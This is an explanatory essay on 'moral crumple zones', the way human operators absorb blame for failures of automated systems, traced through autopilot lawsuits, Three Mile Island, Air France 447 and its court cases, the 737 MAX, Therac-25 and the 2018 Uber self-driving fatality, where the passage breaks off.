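# Moral crumple zones: how human operators take the blame when automated systems fail

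## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term in the mid-2010s while working on the history of aircraft autopilots, and writers on AI now use it well beyond aviation.

In a hypothetical example of a moral crumple zone, a health insurer uses an AI system to write letters to its customers, and an employee must approve each letter before it goes out. A new letter appears on her screen every eight seconds. The screen doesn't show the customer's policy, and opening it takes a minute, which her targets don't allow. She approves a letter that wrongly tells a man his insurance covers an operation. He has the operation and gets a bill he cannot pay. The insurer's internal report lists the cause as "reviewer error",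 her manager dismisses her, and the system continues to write letters at the same rate.

### The definition and its history

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for cases where people wrongly assign responsibility to someone "who had limited control" over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car's body that engineers design to fold in a crash, so that metal takes the force of the impact. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, meaning whoever is nearest the system when it fails, such as a pilot, a safety driver, a clinician or the employee with the letters. Elish notes that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the human, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the human's expense.

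The idea grew out of lawsuits. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a working paper for the research institute Data & Society, Elish and Hwang (2015) examined how American courts assigned liability as autopilots took over more of the flying. The makers of autopilots mostly did not take on more of the liability. A federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and courts applied it whether the pilot used the autopilot, misused it, left it off or acted on faulty information from it. When a small plane crashed in the wake of a large jet, the court in *Klein v. United States* (1975) attributed the crash to the pilot's decision not to engage the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched the autopilot off without knowing it because a switch had no guard. The court ruled for the autopilot's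 maker, holding that a warning in the equipment manual was a sufficient guard. Elish and Hwang called the operator in such a system a "liability sponge", who absorbs in one place the liability for actions spread across many people and machines.

Elish and Hwang call the early cases mixed. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, for example, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's manufacturer, on evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned at the moment it disengaged. They attribute part of the pattern to the fact that a crash usually destroys the evidence that would prove a defect. The cases show that the wrong person can be blamed when a rule assigns responsibility to a job and stays in force as the job changes, but there are too few of them to show how often blame is misplaced.

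The abstract of a conference talk that Elish gave in April 2016, printed in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, still uses "liability sponges" and "moral crumple zones" as two names for the same thing. By the 2019 article, "moral crumple zone" had become the main term and the subject had also changed. The article is about press coverage and official reports, chiefly those on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Elish states that it deals with cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and not with legal liability. The evidence about courts is in the 2015 paper.

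### What must hold in a claimed case

Elish's definition and her comparison with a car imply three conditions for a moral crumple zone, though she does not list them: the operator has limited control over the automated system, takes more blame than that control justifies, and in doing so shields the system from blame.

A person can have a button to stop a system and still have limited control over it. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) says that control requires knowing the particular facts, being able to decide freely, and having suitable alternatives to choose from. The insurer's employee could reject any letter, but she lacked the facts and the time to get them. She was a nominal supervisor, formally in charge of the system but in no position to correct it. Soldiers have worked under similar conditions. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support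 System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes operators of the Patriot missile system who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with displays that were often wrong and too little training.

A person gets excess blame when she is blamed more than her control warrants. Nobody has a scale for this, so in practice people judge it by how others fared. If the employee loses her job and nobody even questions the managers who chose the eight seconds, her blame is out of proportion, whatever her exact share should have been.

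Shielding means that blaming the operator protects the system, or the people who built it or chose to use it. Without shielding, the case is an ordinary injustice to a worker. The insurer's report shields the system because a company that has dismissed a reviewer for carelessness has no obvious reason to slow the letters down.

These conditions rule some cases out. In 1969 a New Jersey driver, Milton Packin, fought a speeding ticket by arguing that his cruise control had been driving, and the court rejected his defense. Elish and Hwang rightly cite the decision as part of a long habit of holding operators responsible for automation, but Packin is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because a driver picks the speed that cruise control holds and can brake at any time. The pilot in *Klein* is a doubtful case for a similar reason, since he could have switched the autopilot on.

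### Operators who really did make a mistake

None of the conditions requires the operator to be innocent. The employee did approve a false letter, and a more suspicious reader might have caught it. Elish likewise has no doubt that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. She objects to what people overlook once they have found the mistake.

In a 1934 accident, for example, both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after takeoff. Federal investigators gave the probable cause as pilot error because the pilot had not tried to use the right fuel tank. According to Elish and Hwang, the same report noted that the fuel gauge had not worked adequately and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without establishing how much fuel it burned. Both failings were relevant to the pilot's mistake. Jerome Lederer, a leading accident investigator, argued in 1974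 for categories that would show such connections, such as "pilot error induced by design of aircraft".

There is still a fair case for holding operators responsible. Elish and Hwang accept that someone has to answer for what machines do, and that machines cannot. Matthias adds that a person who operates a machine as its maker specified accepts responsibility for the results. His reason is that the operator can learn from the manual how the machine will behave, which gives her control of it. That reason does not apply when she cannot predict or check the machine's output, because she then has responsibility without control.

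### Four questions in one

"Who is to blame?" runs together at least four questions, and in the case of the letters they have different answers.

- What caused the harm? The system wrote a false sentence, the employee let it through, and her managers set the pace and kept the policy off her screen. All of these were causes.
- Who is morally at fault? Causing harm is not enough for this. On the account of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it by acting faultily. Whether eight seconds of attention was faulty, when eight seconds was all she had, is open to argument. The decision to allow only eight seconds looks worse.
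- Who is legally liable? This settles who must pay or face a penalty. The insurer might well owe the man his money while the employee owes him nothing.
- What do people write down as the cause? Here, "reviewer error". Anyone who later searches the insurer's files for failures of its AI system will not find this one.

Philosophers have made similar lists. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated responsibility as role, cause, mental capacity and liability. Hart's list leaves out the written record, which belongs in the list here because later counts of accidents depend on it.

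The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* criticizes the common practice of merging the moral and legal questions, which Matthias does deliberately. The answers can differ completely. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes being accountable, which means stepping forward to answer for a harm, from being liable, which means compensating the victim. Under strict liability, a court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone did wrong. An operator can therefore be a crumple zone in the newspapers but not in court, or only in a company's files, so anyone who calls an operator a crumple zone should state which of the four questions they are answering.

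### Scapegoats and many hands

The employee may be a scapegoat, but somebody has to pick a scapegoat, and a moral crumple zone can form without anybody choosing it. Elish finds an example in the rules for certifying autopilots. Under American guidance for small aircraft, an autopilot must leave the pilot three seconds to correct a malfunction while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies behind those figures. As long as the pilot gets the specified time, the autopilot counts as working correctly. If the aircraft then crashes because the handover went badly, the pilot is the only part left that can have failed, even if nobody is covering anything up.

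The separate "problem of many hands" is the difficulty of finding the responsible person at all. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the phrase to a 1980 work. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability, along with the treatment of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies' claim to own their products without being liable for them. Many people build a large system, and as Cooper and colleagues explain her point, the people closest to a mishap are often not the ones who made the decisions behind it. Machine learning involves even more people, since a developer may build on a model that strangers trained at another company. This makes it hard to say who should answer for the false letter. Blaming the employee, as in a moral crumple zone, is one wrong answer, and people settle on it because the employee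 is so easy to find.

### The responsibility gap and the human in the loop

Matthias himself wrote about the responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. He begins with a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. Signals take 20 minutes, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. In his second case, the vehicle steers itself, learning from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and again falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it learned after landing. Matthias concludes that, for a growing class of machines, nobody has enough control to take responsibility justly.

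When a responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, it can lead to a moral crumple zone, in which the wrong person is blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's worry that people who have been harmed, and find no proper target for their anger, will want a scapegoat.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller doubt that the gap is a serious problem. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse through no one's fault, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people disagree about what counts as a reasonable precaution with AI. A moral crumple zone can exist whichever side is right. In the case of the letters, there may be no gap at all, because the managers who set the pace can fairly be blamed, even though the blame falls on the employee.

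Matthias considered an easy way to close the gap. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he dismissed this in a footnote as the "trivial solution" because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always on hand.

Organisations have since adopted something close to it by putting a human in the loop, meaning a person who must monitor or approve what an automated system does, or who can override it. This is meant to give human judgment the last word. Matthias did not foresee that the human might be present and still unable to check. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers against placing a human in the loop carelessly, because that person might serve many different purposes and each needs its own conditions.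 *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research suggesting that the arrangement makes people more willing to adopt AI but may make the results less accurate. It also cites an argument that human oversight lends legitimacy to flawed government algorithms and protects the vendors and agencies behind them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use the harsher phrase "laundering responsibility" for common approaches to AI safety, some of which push the control of risk down to operators and users. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, considers drone swarms, where one person may supervise many aircraft through a combined display, and expects blame to fall on the nearest operator unless organisations decide beforehand who answers for what.

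### Blaming the machine

People also make the opposite mistake and blame the machine to excuse themselves, which is another of Nissenbaum's four barriers. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet plays a part in the death but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues describe a subtler version. Engineers build a tumour detector that is right 94% of the time, and when it misses a tumour they reply that it is performing as promised, as if no one had chosen to release a detector with that error rate. They also describe the reverse, "the human user as scapegoat", in which a manufacturer blames misuse for errors that a misleading interface caused.

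Because of the first habit, a critic of crumple zones has to be careful about where to shift the blame. Elish and Hwang want courts and lawmakers to treat software as an extension of the engineers and designers who made it, rather than hold the software itself accountable. If the insurer's report had given the cause as "AI error", the employee might have kept her job, but the managers who chose the eight seconds would have escaped blame just as easily.

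## Accident reports from aviation and nuclear power

Unlike the insurer's report, which is invented, the reports from aviation and nuclear power are real, and the investigators who compiled them had access to the wreckage, the recordings and the people in charge. In her 2019 article, Elish compares what investigators and historians established about Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447 with what newspapers and broadcasters told the public, and asks whether blame shifted toward the operators in the coverage. She doesn't claim new insight into the causes. She quotes a few stories she considers typical, without sampling the coverage or counting stories, so her comparison can show that one-sided accounts were published but not how much of the coverage was one-sided.

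### Three Mile Island

Part of the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, melted on March 28, 1979, three months after the reactor entered commercial service. In the reactor, water in one set of pipes carries heat from the core to a second set, where water turns to steam and drives a turbine. If the water stops carrying heat away from the core, the core melts. The designers relied on automatic safety systems, each with at least one backup, to prevent this.

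Elish takes her account of the night from published histories. At about 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow in the second set of pipes. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup systems started. A relief valve that had opened to let pressure out of the core then jammed open, and cooling water drained through it. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

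The operators faced many alarms at once. No instrument directly showed the level of cooling water, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that the safety system had started. For more than 16 hours the core lacked adequate cooling, and over a third of it melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story that spring began by saying that the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one because they couldn't tell what was happening in the reactor. It mentioned only at the end that poor control-room design often makes this hard to tell. According to Elish, reporters were working from press releases by the plant's management, the governor's office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,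 the federal regulator. The management and the regulator both had reasons to prefer a story that blamed the operators. The clogged pipe had been causing problems for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test the valves and document the tests in a way that cut corners to save time and money. An official at the regulator thought the industry's valve maintenance was under-regulated.

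Elish's contrast between investigators and the press is less clear-cut for Three Mile Island. In October 1979, President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described systemic problems and a bad "mindset" at the plant. One of its central recommendations was better design of the displays and controls operators use. But the commission also wrote in the report's opening pages that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor, so a reporter could have cited it in support of "human error". "Human failures" can include those of managers and designers, but Elish observes that people who invoke human error generally mean the operator's.

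The story was still being told in 1999, when the journalist Mike Gray said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. He may well be right, but the operators' job was to act on their readings, which were wrong.

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a different lesson and called Three Mile Island a "normal accident", meaning that a system with so many tightly connected parts will sooner or later fail in a way nobody planned for. His account places less blame on the operators but, taken alone, also places less on the managers, since nobody can be blamed much for an inevitable accident. Kroll and colleagues, who draw lessons for AI from Three Mile Island and other disasters, reject the idea that such events are unforeseeable. They argue that people usually knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act on them. The weeks of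 trouble with the clogged pipe support this view.

### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The flight recorders lay on the seabed for 23 months. The final report, published in July 2012 by the BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents, reconstructs the last minutes of the flight almost second by second.

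The airplane was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The bad readings also switched the flight computers from "normal law" to a form of "alternate law" in which they would no longer block a command that would stall the airplane, that is, tilt the wings so steeply against the oncoming air that they lose lift.

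The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the pilots' screen showed no message about it. The messages that did appear described consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and quickly replaced one another. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought could make a crew worry about flying too fast. A pilot with that worry may raise the nose.

The copilot who was flying raised the nose sharply while he struggled to keep the wings level. The stall warning, a synthetic voice calling "STALL", sounded briefly. His colleague called out that they had lost the airspeed readings, began reading the messages aloud, noticed the climb, and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but the airplane kept climbing. At 2:10:51 the warning returned and sounded for 54 seconds without a break, but neither pilot mentioned it. The copilot who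 was flying increased thrust and kept pulling back, and the airplane reached about 38,000 feet before it began to drop.

The captain came back at about 2:11:42. The airplane was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and within seconds the stall warning stopped. The warning depends on the measured angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which the computers are designed to treat as invalid whenever the measured speed is below 60 knots. The warning therefore went silent when the stall was at its deepest. When the flying pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then seems to have reacted by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

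Each pilot steered with a small stick beside his seat. The sticks do not move together, so neither pilot could easily see or feel what the other was doing. At 2:11:37 the second copilot took over the controls, and the first took them back almost at once without saying so. Late in the descent, both were moving their sticks at the same time. The recordings end at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

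The BEA's conclusions help explain the headlines that followed. They describe the accident as a succession of six events, of which the first is the false speed readings and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do. Anyone who read no further would have seen the accident as mostly the pilots' doing. The reasons for the crew's behavior are in a separate, later list. They include no training in manual flying at high altitude, no clear display of the speed disagreement, and early warnings so brief that they could seem false.

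CNN reported in its headline that the pilots had failed to react swiftly. The story mentioned the ice, but didn't mention until the second half that Airbus knew of the icing problem and that the probes were starting to be replaced. The first airplane had received its new probes on May 30, 2009, two days before the crash. Elish presents CNN's story as typical of the American coverage. Some trade coverage was more balanced. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) led with the blocked probes and put the pilots' inputs second.

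Elish also found a 1986 newspaper article about the A320, an earlier Airbus with similar computerized controls. In it, an aviation expert promised that the computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". People who have heard for years that an airplane corrects its pilots' mistakes are likely to suspect the pilots when it crashes.

### Seventeen years in the French courts

Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash in 2019. A panel of the appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, and in April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial court found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. Prosecutors appealed, and on May 21, 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies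 of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the appeal judges listed the faults of Airbus and Air France. Airbus had not provided a message explaining the failure in its first seconds. It had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure before the accident, had been slow to inform the airlines, and had kept the failure in the category "major" when the more serious "dangerous" would have allowed regulators to ground the airplane. Air France had not trained its pilots for the situation and had given too little weight to the icing incidents its own crews reported in 2008 and 2009. The judges held that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths.

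Both courts found carelessness but disagreed over whether it had caused the crash. When a trained person acts between a manager's decision and a crash, the decision can seem too remote to count as a cause. Airbus relied on this reasoning in its defense, arguing that the pilots' errors had broken the causal chain. The appeal judges examined the case file and rejected the argument.

The court may have overcorrected. It found the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). As a description of causes, that is hard to reconcile with the BEA's six events, and about as one-sided as the headlines of 2012. The French pilots' union, SNPL, asked for less in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), where it objected to placing the responsibility on the pilots alone.

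It is also still disputed when the airplane became impossible to recover. The appeal judges relied on experts who said that the crew could still have recovered it at 35,000 feet. The airplane was at about that altitude when the captain returned, and the BEA thought that by then it was "doubtless already too late". If the BEA is right, the stall warning's perverse behavior confused the crew but probably did not decide the outcome, and the first minute and a half matters far more.

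The convictions may be overturned. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and noted that the prosecutors at the first trial had also taken the opposite view. Air France will appeal too, according to Newsday (2026), and the case could go on for years.

### The pilot in command and the certified autopilot

Elish argues that two features of American aviation rules steer blame toward pilots before any accident happens. One is 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot-in-command rule that courts applied in the autopilot lawsuits, which also makes the pilot "the final authority" on the airplane's operation. The rule's wording has stayed the same for decades, and Elish writes that responsibility "has not scaled accordingly" as software, designers and airlines have taken over more of the flying.

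Giving the pilot authority makes passengers safer, because in an emergency somebody must be able to decide without asking permission, and everyone should know who that is. The regulation also makes the pilot responsible for the whole operation, which this reasoning does not justify. Lawmakers could narrow that responsibility without reducing the pilot's authority.

Flight 447 shows what can go wrong with the idea behind the regulation, although the regulation did not apply to a French airliner over the Atlantic. The captain left the cockpit without stating which copilot was in charge. The BEA inferred that he had implicitly chosen the one who was flying. That copilot had 2,936 hours of experience, and his colleague had 6,547. After the autopilot disconnected, leadership passed to the more experienced man without either of them saying so. For part of the emergency, it was unclear who had final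 authority.

The other feature is certification, which allows the pilot a few seconds to take over. Elish extends this point to Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when its speed data became unreliable, as its makers intended, so the automation had not technically failed. She argues that regulators certify the autopilot as software, but that no certificate covers how it and the pilot work together in practice. However, the guidance she cites applies to small airplanes, and Flight 447 was an A330, a large airliner.

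The BEA's findings support Elish's argument better than her own citation does. Regulators had approved the A330 on the expectation that a crew who lost their speed readings would steady the airplane, work out what had happened and apply the right procedure. The failure's "major" rating depended on this expectation. The BEA concluded that it did not hold in the accident. The BEA also recognized that a crew too startled to control the flight path will not manage to diagnose the problem either.

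Two other details in the BEA's report fit this pattern. On most airplanes, a pilot has to pull back harder as the airplane slows toward a stall, which serves as a warning. The A330 lacks this cue. Regulators accepted this because the computers would prevent a stall, but in alternate law the pilot has neither that protection nor the cue. The Pitot probes met requirements stricter than the certification standard, but the standard did not represent the icing conditions that airplanes meet at high altitude. Both designs had been approved on assumptions that failed just when the pilots had to take over. The pilots were also less prepared than the rules assumed, since long reliance on automation tends to erode vigilance and flying skill.

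### Did the pilots simply fly badly?

The pilots did make serious mistakes, as the BEA plainly stated. The airplane responded correctly to the controls, and the engines worked. Investigators could understand the first sharp pull on the stick as a reaction to shock, but they found it much harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling. Elish acknowledges that the crew had enough information to react, but adds that the system had left them badly placed to use it.

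One way to divide the blame is to compare the crew with other trained crews, which the BEA could partly do because other flights had lost their speed readings in similar ways. Almost all the crews on those flights who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. As far as the investigators could tell, none of them carried out the emergency maneuver for unreliable speed while cruising. The Flight 447 crew behaved the same way in both respects, and a mistake that nearly every crew makes is better blamed on training and design.

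In the earlier incidents, the airplanes had stayed close to their flight paths, which is why Airbus, Air France and the regulators believed they had the risk under control. This crew's long climb was different, and if the pilots deserve blame, they deserve it mainly for that. A fair account would hold them partly responsible, rather than wholly responsible as Airbus's argument in court would have done.

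### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor set off a new automatic system, called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing's safety assessment for certification had assumed that pilots would recognize such a movement and quickly counter it with a procedure they already knew, so a failure to do so would look like their fault. After the first crash, Boeing drew attention to that procedure, and a reader could easily conclude that a better crew would have used it.

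Within five months, a second crew, at a different airline, lost an airplane in much the same way, which made it implausible to blame one set of weak pilots. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new system. The company argued to regulators that the system's good record in a military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker, was enough evidence, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not learn about. Regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year.

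This is stronger evidence of limited control than anything in the Air France case. The pilots of Flight 447 had at least heard of stalls and unreliable speed readings, and had practiced for both, however poorly. A pilot can't be expected to diagnose a system's behavior when its maker has kept the relevant facts from him. On Matthias's account, control requires knowledge of the particular facts, so such a pilot hardly controls the system.

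### Therac-25 and the conditions Elish infers

Elish includes one case in which the operators escaped most of the blame. The Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. When a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not. The technician would then give the dose again. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and injured patients and families sued the manufacturer. In a June 1986 headline, the *New York Times* attributed a death to a "Computer Mistake".

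The technicians had made a slip at the keyboard, so an operator's error was part of the cause here too, and it did not draw the blame to them. Elish looks for what was different and finds three things, which she offers as conditions under which crumple zones are likely to form. (They are separate from the three conditions that decide whether a case counts as one.)

- **Timing.** Crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicized accident, when the press needs an explanation and investigators don't yet have one. The Therac-25 overdoses came to light slowly, and by the time the public heard of them, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer.
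- **The operator's position.** The technicians had no way to know that anything was wrong, except from patients who felt pain. At Three Mile Island the operators knew the plant was malfunctioning but lacked the information or authority to correct it. On Flight 447 the signs were partly visible. An operator who could see trouble and had controls within reach is easier to blame.
- **How the system failed.** The Therac-25 did not do what its designers intended. In the other two accidents, Elish argues, the system performed as designed, and the weakness was in the design itself. With no obvious defect to point at, people look to the operator.

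The delay over the Therac-25 protected the technicians, but it may also have exposed more patients to the machine. Kroll and colleagues blame part of the delay on overconfidence in the design, which led operators and regulators to discount incidents. Blaming the manufacturer also left open which people inside it were responsible. Nissenbaum used the accidents to illustrate the problem of many hands, because many programmers and executives had played some part.

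The third condition fits Three Mile Island badly, because the relief valve jammed when it was supposed to close. Elish could reply that designers should expect valves to jam, but by that standard almost any failure is a design failure, and the contrast with the Therac-25 weakens. The three accidents also differ in at least three ways, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered.

The 737 MAX is a useful test of Elish's three conditions because she did not use it to form them. All three held after the first crash: the publicity was immediate, the pilots had controls and a procedure, and MCAS responded to the false reading as designed. Yet the blame moved to Boeing within months. At best, the conditions predict where blame falls first. It took a second crash to move the blame in this case and a long criminal process in the other.

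These cases don't show how common moral crumple zones are. Elish chose famous accidents, Three Mile Island and Flight 447 because they fit the pattern and the Therac-25 because it doesn't. Accidents of that size also attract unusually thorough investigations, which made it possible to compare the headlines with the facts. Smaller accidents might produce more misplaced blame, because no one looks past the operator, or less, because the press has less need to find someone to blame. Elish also notes that highly automated airplanes have made flying significantly safer overall, and the crashes that automation prevents leave no reports to study. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to take every accident of some type over a fixed period and record whom the investigators and the press each held responsible.

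## The 2018 Uber death and the Tesla Autopilot cases

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was sitting at the wheel. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447 and the two 737 MAX airplanes, who died in their crashes, Vasquez survived and could be tried. Arizona prosecuted her but not Uber.

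The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's sensor logs, video of Vasquez from a camera inside the car, and her phone's streaming records.

### The last six seconds

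The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It was traveling north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
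| About 6 | | Looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle, outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Reclassified it as "other", standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, traveling along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, traveling along the next lane | |
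| 1.5 | "Other", standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; recognized an emergency and held back from braking | |
| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine her direction. It assumed by default that a vehicle or bicycle would probably continue along its lane and that an object classified as "other" would stay where it was. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, each either stationary or heading north in the next lane.

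Classifying her correctly as a pedestrian might not have saved her either. Although Uber had trained its operators for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course, its software did not include crossing the road among a pedestrian's possible goals unless the person was near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only after tracking them as a pedestrian without interruption. Uber's operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on test drives.

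The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed the car to wait one second if avoiding a collision would take hard braking, above about 0.7 g. The delay gave the system time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over, but the system gave the operator no alert during that second. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently in traffic. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, although hard braking might have made the impact less severe.

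Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up. At the permitted rate of 5 meters per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted deceleration of 7 meters per second squared. So even without the one-second wait, it could not have reached that deceleration before it hit Herzberg. Uber later removed the wait and quadrupled the permitted rate of build-up.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain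 got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

That night, Vasquez was the only safeguard left. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 percent of that time looking down toward the bottom of the center console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Throughout the trip, her phone account was streaming a television show, which the safety magazine ISHN identified as *The Voice*. Vasquez told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been paying attention to the tablet on which operators logged events. The tablet's records show that she did not touch it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

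Many people judged the crash from the car's own video, which Elish says websites and television played over and over. The video made the street look much darker than it was. In it, Herzberg emerges from the dark about two seconds before impact, which makes it look as if nobody could have stopped in time. Four nights later, an officer driving the same car could make out a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so that distance overstates how far away an operator would have noticed Herzberg. Using a more cautious calculation that allowed for the curve before the crash site, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

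### One operator, rarely checked

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat beside the driver with a laptop and logged anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October, after installing a tablet that made logging easier. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. Vasquez had started training for the laptop job, and Uber switched her to the combined job on October 25. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

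The tablet made the logging simpler, but the person at the wheel now had to look away from the road to do it. Uber also lost a second person who could watch the road, and whose presence would have made it harder for the driver to watch television.

Uber filmed its operators with a camera inside each car, but supervisors seldom looked at the video, and usually only after somebody had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these few checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

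Those 18 cases show that Uber knew its operators used phones at the wheel, and the true number was probably higher because hardly anyone was checking. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Nine months after the crash, Uber was again putting two people in each car, and a new camera chimed when the operator at the wheel looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also capped time in the driver's seat at four hours a shift. It made these changes within nine months, which suggests it could have made many of them before the crash.

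### What the NTSB put first

The NTSB ranked the causes of the crash. The probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and not taking adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it has usually worked. The NTSB attributed all three failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The last factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

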